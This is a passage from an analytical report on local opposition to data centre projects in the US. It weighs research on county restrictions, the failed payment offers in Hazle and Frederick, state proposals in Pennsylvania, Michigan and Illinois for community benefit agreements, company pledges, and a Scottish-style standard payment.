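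Many residents have little time to react. Miklian searched for local news coverage of newly announced projects and found 15 counties where journalists had given the date of an upcoming hearing, vote or meeting. The median notice was 12 days. By the month a project first appeared in Miklian's records, journalists had reported on it in 60 per cent of counties with at least three local news outlets, compared with 40 per cent of those with fewer.

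The evidence that early restrictions stop construction is weaker. By October 2026, construction had started on 16 per cent of the 110 projects in counties that adopted a restriction within six months of the announcement, compared with 47 per cent of 788 other projects. But companies announced 86 of the 110 projects in 2026, so most had had less than ten months to start. When Miklian compared projects announced in the same month and adjusted for their size, the gap shrank from 31 percentage points to about 8. The margin of error runs from 17 points fewer starts to 2 points more, so the true effect could be zero.

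Miklian was surprised to find that construction had started on 17 of the 71 projects where he found a record of organised opposition before the restriction, but on only one of the 39 where he found none. He suggests that residents often organise once a company applies for a permit, when it may be too late for a pause that covers only new applications to stop the project. His sources may also have missed some of the protests. The result therefore doesn't show that protest helps developers.

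Even a larger gap would not prove that restrictions had stopped the projects. Of the 24 projects that companies cancelled in counties with early restrictions, ten were recorded as cancelled before the restriction and another six in the same month. A project can fail because its developer runs out of money or can't get a grid connection, and a council may adopt a restriction afterwards to deal with the next applicant.

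The study also matches projects to restrictions by county, although a city's rules apply only inside the city. One restriction, in Independence, Missouri, explicitly exempts a data centre that the study counts as affected by it. The compilers of the restrictions database had marked 234 of the 603 entries for further checking.

Miklian describes a strong tendency for restrictions to spread to neighbouring counties, but his test of whether shared opposition groups spread them was inconclusive. After a county adopted a restriction, a neighbour with the same opposition group was more likely to adopt one too within three months. But there were only five such cases, and the margin of error again includes zero.

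The finding about the first six months is the useful one for a developer deciding when to offer money. Miklian did not record payments, however, so the data don't show whether an offer in that period would work.

### Were the offers too late, or would any offer have failed?

One explanation for the failed offers is that they came too late. NorthPoint offered households money seven months after Hazle had rejected its project. Frederick County announced its package eight months after the council had approved the new zone and two months after the courts had cancelled the vote. By then, many residents had organised against data centres, and an offer could easily look like an attempt to buy them off.

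Secrecy made some of these disputes worse. TechSpot reports that some Hazle residents suspect NorthPoint and local officials of withholding important details. According to Miklian, residents of Waterloo, Iowa, pressed for a pause on data centres after learning that the city had already offered a developer tax breaks and land for one dollar. The council adopted a pause. Residents in these places objected partly to how officials had made the decision, and a larger payment would not change that.

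A lack of guarantees is a weaker explanation. Frederick's draft agreement would have bound every later owner of the site, which few data centre agreements do, and it still failed. Weak guarantees were more plausibly part of the problem in Hazle, where NorthPoint had only announced its terms.

The other explanation is that many people now oppose data centres in general, whatever a developer offers. Several interviewees told the Federation of American Scientists that complaints used to be about noise, air pollution or a site's distance from homes, but had broadened over the previous six to twelve months into "blanket opposition unrelated to any specific project". One local government interviewee described "an entire population that hates it".

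The interviewees included local officials and economic development leaders, some of whom may see opposition as less reasonable than the opponents do. The same local government interviewee called the national movement "largely misinformed or uninformed". But Meagan Niebler, who works with the other side at a non-profit law firm that advises communities on environmental protection, has made a similar observation. She said that more communities want to stop data centres than to reach a deal. Cheuk (2026), in *‘An imperfect solution’ gains traction in data center fight*, reports her view and a count by the news site Heatmap, which found that developers cancelled at least 20 projects in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition.

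Miklian's data give this explanation some support. Of the 445 counties that adopted restrictions, 256 had no data centre project on record, so residents there can't have been reacting to a late or secretive offer from a local developer. They may have disliked data centres in general, or their officials may have wanted rules in place before the first application arrived. Miklian favours the second interpretation.

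The November ballots are harder to explain by bad timing alone, because a ban applies to every future developer, including one that would consult residents early and publish all its terms. People who objected only to how a particular company had behaved would have had less reason to support a ban. But some of the 26 binding questions proposed conditions on developers rather than bans, and Port Washington's voters asked for control over incentives, so at least some of the opposition seems to be about the terms.

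Both explanations could be right. Distrust can spread from one project to another, so bad offers may have helped create the general opposition. An open and generous offer could then fail because of what other companies had done earlier.

The failures in Hazle and Frederick may also make payments look less effective than they are. Developers tend to offer the most where they expect the most resistance, as NorthPoint did after losing its vote. If large offers go mainly to hostile places, they will often fail even if each one wins some people over. A payment that prevented a dispute would attract little attention and be hard for researchers to find.

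A fairer test would be an offer that a developer made publicly when it first announced the project, with the money secured and the council still free to refuse. If residents rejected offers like that as often as late ones, general opposition would be the better explanation. None of the four offers meets those conditions.

No one appears to have measured trust in any of these places before and after a payment. Miklian recorded restrictions, votes and construction, which are closer to acceptance than to trust. National polls can track opinion over time, but they don't follow the residents of a host that received money. Hazle would be a good place to start, because no household has been paid yet. When NorthPoint announced its offer, Brian Stahl, an executive vice president, said the company intended to "earn the trust of this community every single day". Surveying residents now and again after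 the cheques arrive could show whether the company had earned their trust.

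## Should states or companies set the terms instead?

Hazle Township and Frederick County each had to work out on its own what to ask a developer for. Several states now want to set some of the terms for every host community, and the largest companies have published promises that apply wherever they build.

### Why a small town bargains badly

Local officials with years of data centre experience told the Federation of American Scientists that they had learned about CBAs only in the previous six months. Nearly all the officials it interviewed had wondered how other places dealt with the same problems, and most relied on informal calls to find out. A large developer, by contrast, negotiates in many places and knows what each accepted. Even a big city can misjudge a long contract. Chicago leased its parking to a private company for 75 years, and the company recovered its costs and made a profit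 in under ten years.

A host also has few chances to correct a mistake. In 2026 some people in El Paso tried to get the city to end its agreement with Meta, but the council refused. NJEDA, New Jersey's economic development agency, cites this as an example of how hard it is to undo a deal built on large incentives.

Rivalry between towns weakens their bargaining position. Suppose a data centre would pay $10 million a year in full local tax and cost its host $2 million in services. Two neighbouring towns would each gain from any deal above $2 million, so a developer that could use either site can bargain the payment down until the winner gains almost nothing. If the state barred both towns from accepting less than $8 million, the winner would gain $6 million. This works only if the developer would still build at that price and has no equally good site in another state.

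New Jersey has started by advising municipalities. Its agency helps them understand grid filings, water projections and tax estimates, and provides a template agreement they can adapt. This should help a town that lacks expertise, but a town with good advice can still lose a project to a neighbour that asks for less.

### What three states would require

Cheuk writes that Pennsylvania's rules, like the bills in Illinois and Michigan, would make companies negotiate with communities until both sides agree. Pennsylvania's rules, the only ones of the three in force, are weaker than Cheuk describes.

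Pennsylvania's *Executive Order 2026-05* (2026), which Governor Josh Shapiro signed on 18 August, gives developers of data centres with a peak demand above 25 megawatts two routes to state environmental permits. If a developer signs a consent order, a binding contract with the state's environmental department, the department reviews its applications as they arrive. Otherwise, the review starts only once the project has all its local approvals. On both routes, the department issues no permit until those approvals are in place. If local approval takes 12 months and state review takes six, signing could cut the wait for permits from 18 months to about 12.

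The consent order includes a set of state standards known as GRID. Under the version in Pennsylvania DCED's *The Governor's Responsible Infrastructure Development (GRID) Standards*, published in May, the developer commits only to "good faith discussions" about a CBA. The host can waive any of the subjects the CBA should cover. Before the data centre opens, the developer must give the state either the agreement or "the status of discussions", so the centre could open without an agreement.

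The template consent order that followed in August seems slightly firmer. According to PennFuture's *Governor Shapiro's Data Center Executive Order*, an analysis by two environmental groups, the developer must offer a CBA to municipal and county officials. The host still has limited power to hold out for a better offer, because Pennsylvania law requires every municipality to allow each kind of land use somewhere. If a project meets the zoning code, a disagreement about money would not normally stop it.

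Under the consent order, the department can fine a developer $25,000 to $100,000 a day for a breach, and the terms also bind later owners and tenants. But Bockis, Dixon and Witmer, in *Pennsylvania Data Center Order Makes Consent Agreements Key*, expect developers to negotiate the template's terms project by project. Residents can complain about a breach but cannot impose the fines. The executive order gives nobody a right to sue the state for failing to follow it, and a later governor could rescind it. Shapiro said in *Gov. Shapiro's Remarks at Signing Ceremony* that the state House had passed the standards as a bill but the Senate would not hold a vote.

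One of the job terms, the minimum payroll, is also too low to protect most of the required jobs. A developer must create 50 jobs within four years, each paying at least 125 per cent of the state's average wage. After that, the minimum annual payroll is $1.5 million, or only $30,000 per job. A company could cut most of the jobs and still meet that minimum, so the state would need to enforce the number of jobs separately every year.

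The executive order should make data centres easier to check. It bans state agencies from signing non-disclosure agreements about them and requires operating data centres to file yearly reports of their monthly energy and water use, starting in July 2027. PennFuture points out that the ban does not cover municipal or county officials, and that the order leaves open whether the public will see the reports.

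A Michigan House bill would give hosts more power. Under the bill, as summarised in BillTrack50's *MI HB6137* (2026), a data centre could get neither local permits nor a grid connection without an approved CBA. The local government would decide whether the agreement served public health, safety and welfare, and the state utility commission would decide whether it benefited other electricity customers. Each would have 90 days to approve or deny it. The agreement would bind all future owners and operators.

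An agreement could still cover little. MultiState, a company that tracks state legislation, lists five subjects: local hiring, water use, infrastructure costs, community funding and home efficiency. An agreement would have to address at least half of them, so a developer could choose three and leave out both water and community funding. Noise is not on the list, but a separate bill would require a noise study.

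Two Senate bills divide the same requirement between them, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan Senate Democrats push for stricter data center energy, worker rules*. One would require the agreement, and the other would withhold permits until it is in place. The House bill went to committee in June with 27 sponsors, all Democrats. It would take effect only if seven related bills also passed, and Republicans lead the House, according to Michigan Public's *New data center regulations proposed in the Michigan Senate* (2026). Any bill that hasn't passed when the current legislature ends this month will have to start again.

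The Illinois POWER Act would give residents the most direct role. The Senate version, *SB4016* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), would require CBAs, ban non-disclosure agreements and make hyperscale data centres report their water use every quarter. The developer would have to reach its CBA with a coalition of community organisations or an advisory board formed by the municipal government. Capitol News Illinois reports that residents, organisations and local officials would sit on the board and enforce the CBA.

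Illinois lawmakers adjourned at the start of June without acting on the bill and kept the state's data centre tax breaks (Illinois Clean Jobs Coalition, *Ignoring affordability concerns, Illinois lawmakers continue data center tax breaks*, 2026). Talks broke down again in the autumn session (Doughterty, *Data center inaction*, 2026). The last chance to pass the bill is a short session in January, according to *Negotiations Over Illinois Data Center Regulations Stall* (Gopal, 2026).

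| | Pennsylvania | Michigan | Illinois POWER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who speaks for the host | Municipal and county officials | Local government, with the utility commission acting for other electricity customers | A coalition of community organisations or an advisory board |
| If there is no agreement | The project can go ahead if it has local approval | No local permits and no grid connection | An agreement is required, but the official synopsis has no procedure for a deadlock |
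| Latest known status | In force since August 2026 | In committee | Stalled, with a last chance in January 2027 |

A board may not represent residents better than their council does. Residents can vote out a councillor, but a municipal government that wants a data centre could fill an advisory board with its supporters. Local governments may also resist sharing the role. The Illinois State Association of Counties' *Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) records the association's opposition to the POWER Act but gives no reason. In its analysis, PennFuture argues for involving residents directly and prefers to call a deal between a developer and officials a "host community agreement" so that nobody mistakes it for one that residents negotiated.

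### Delay and the right to refuse

The industry's main objection is delay. Brad Tietz of the Data Center Coalition told Cheuk that a developer could spend 10 or 12 months negotiating over a project that then fails because opposition has grown. Under the Illinois bill, a municipality could hold up a project just by being slow to appoint an advisory board. Tietz would have more confidence if permitting could proceed during the negotiations.

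This is a fair complaint about open-ended talks, but the only strong leverage most small towns have is the power to refuse or delay a permit, which they lose once they issue it. Meagan Niebler, whose law firm advises communities, said it is "very hard" to get large companies to talk openly with residents, who often need legal leverage to be heard.

Pennsylvania's timetable suggests a compromise in which the state reviews a project while the developer and host negotiate, but issues no permits until the host has decided. A deadline like Michigan's 90 days would limit the delay further, though Michigan's covers only the decision on a finished agreement, not the talks that produce it. A host that has not agreed by the deadline should be treated as having refused, because a developer could just wait if silence counted as consent.

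Bockis and colleagues raise a different problem with Pennsylvania's order. If a developer does not sign the consent order, the municipality must decide on the project before the state has assessed its environmental effects. A council could approve a data centre in March and learn in September that its generators need stricter controls. The lawyers also question whether the department can lawfully postpone a review when some permit programmes set deadlines for its decisions.

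A more basic objection from opponents of data centres is that a required agreement can make approval look settled. Once a law requires residents to negotiate terms, a meeting about whether to have the data centre can easily become one about what to ask for. The developer may then cite residents' participation as support. LeRoy, whose organisation co-published the first handbook on CBAs 25 years ago, worries that developers will use the agreements to "whitewash bad deals".

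Abre' Conner, who directs the NAACP's environmental justice centre, sees a use for CBAs when residents cannot stop a project. That is reasonable, but residents need to know which projects they really cannot stop, and the developer has an interest in making every project look unstoppable. An official interviewed by the Federation of American Scientists advised deciding, before any developer arrives, whether a community wants data centres, where, and on what conditions. A state could require two separate votes, with the first on whether to allow the project at all. Michigan's bill at least lets the local government block a project by denying an agreement.

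### Taxes and electricity rates

LeRoy argues that states should deal with taxes and electricity rates before anyone negotiates local benefits. He wants states to repeal sales tax exemptions, require data centres to pay full property tax and put them in their own class of electricity customer.

Repealing an exemption is easy to check because the change is in a public law. But most of the money would go to the state, so a host would benefit only if the state shared it. Suppose a company spends $4 billion on taxable equipment and materials for a $5 billion campus. A 6 per cent sales tax would raise $240 million, and a one-tenth share would give the host $24 million, more than the $20 million that Lancaster's developer owes under its CBA. The host would receive more each time the company replaced its servers. But if repeal led the company to build in another state, there would be no revenue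 to share.

Ordinary property tax has paid for visible improvements in some places. *No Free Ride*, a paper for the think tank Third Way (Schmidt, 2026), reports that Quincy, Washington, used its data centre revenue to replace a hospital, improve its high school and lower residents' property taxes. Assessments and tax rates are usually public, so residents can see what a data centre owes, although an assessor's valuation of the servers can be hard to challenge.

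Virginia has begun to tax the electricity that data centres use, and Schmidt reports that this should raise $600 million a year. A tax on electricity avoids arguments about what a server is worth, since a meter records the amount used. The revenue goes to the state, so its effect on host communities depends on how the legislature spends it.

Separate electricity rates for data centres could protect far more people than a local agreement. The Pennsylvania order cites the PJM grid monitor's finding that data centres accounted for $29.4 billion, or 46 per cent, of the cost of the last four auctions to secure enough power plants.

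Rates for large users work partly by making a company pay for power it reserves but doesn't use. If a data centre reserves 100 megawatts and uses only 50, a utility that has built for 100 may have to recover the cost of the unused capacity from its other customers. A Michigan Senate bill would require large users to pay for at least 90 per cent of the power they reserve, so this company would pay for 90 megawatts. The bill would also require 20-year contracts, which would make it expensive for the company to leave early.

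Anyone can read a published rate, but judging whether it covers the full cost of serving data centres takes expertise and access to the utility's accounts. Residents would depend on the state commission or a consumer advocate to make that judgement. Pennsylvania's governor has ordered a state lawyer to argue for such rates before the commission, but the order does not set them.

### What are company pledges worth?

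Seven of the largest AI companies have signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which the White House published in March 2026. They promised to build, bring or buy new power supplies and to pay for the grid upgrades their data centres need. The Pennsylvania order describes the pledge as non-binding. Schmidt, who wants more data centres built, considers voluntary commitments useful but no substitute for clear rules.

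Microsoft had published its own pledges in January, including promises to pay enough for electricity that its data centres would not raise residents' bills, and not to ask local governments to reduce its property taxes. The tax pledge is easy to check because an abatement normally needs a public vote. The electricity pledge is much harder to check, since bills rise for many reasons and an outsider would need to know what bills would have been without the data centre.

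One advantage of a company-wide pledge over a negotiated agreement is that a town with no lawyers gets the same promise as a large city. But the company can change the pledge, and a developer building for that company may never have made it. A host could solve both problems by writing the pledge into its contract.

### A standard payment

Scotland has a simpler way to decide how much a host receives. Onshore wind farms usually pay £5,000 per megawatt each year, so anyone who knows a wind farm's capacity can work out what it should pay. The rate comes from government guidance, which recommends that it rise with inflation for as long as the wind farm operates. The payment is voluntary, and planners cannot take it into account when deciding whether to approve the wind farm. Ireland instead requires a payment of €2 per megawatt-hour from projects that win support in its renewable electricity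 auctions.

Neither scheme covers data centres, but the method would be easy to adapt. At Scotland's rate, the operator of a 1,000-megawatt campus would pay £5 million a year. The rate would need rethinking, because a data centre can run close to full capacity all day while a wind farm usually produces much less than its maximum. A standard payment would reduce rivalry between towns and leave them more time to negotiate site-specific matters such as noise and the distance to the nearest homes.

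A second Illinois bill comes closest to a standard payment for data centres. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *SB4203* (2026), introduced in May, a data centre would have to sign a CBA with its host to receive the state sales tax exemption. Without an agreement, it could still build but would pay the tax. The company would make a minimum payment every year on top of its normal taxes, and at least half of the money would go to homeowners. Tenants would have no claim on that half. The host would publish a yearly report, and the state could take back the exemption if the company broke the agreement.

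The bill has a serious flaw. It sets the minimum at 10 per cent of the property tax due in the year before the agreement, ignoring any abatement. For a new data centre, the site could still be an empty field that year. If the tax on the field were $20,000 a year, the minimum would be $2,000, even if the tax on the finished campus would be $5 million. The host could negotiate for more, but it would again have to bargain on its own. Setting the minimum at 10 per cent of each year's full tax would raise it to $500,000 once the campus was complete.
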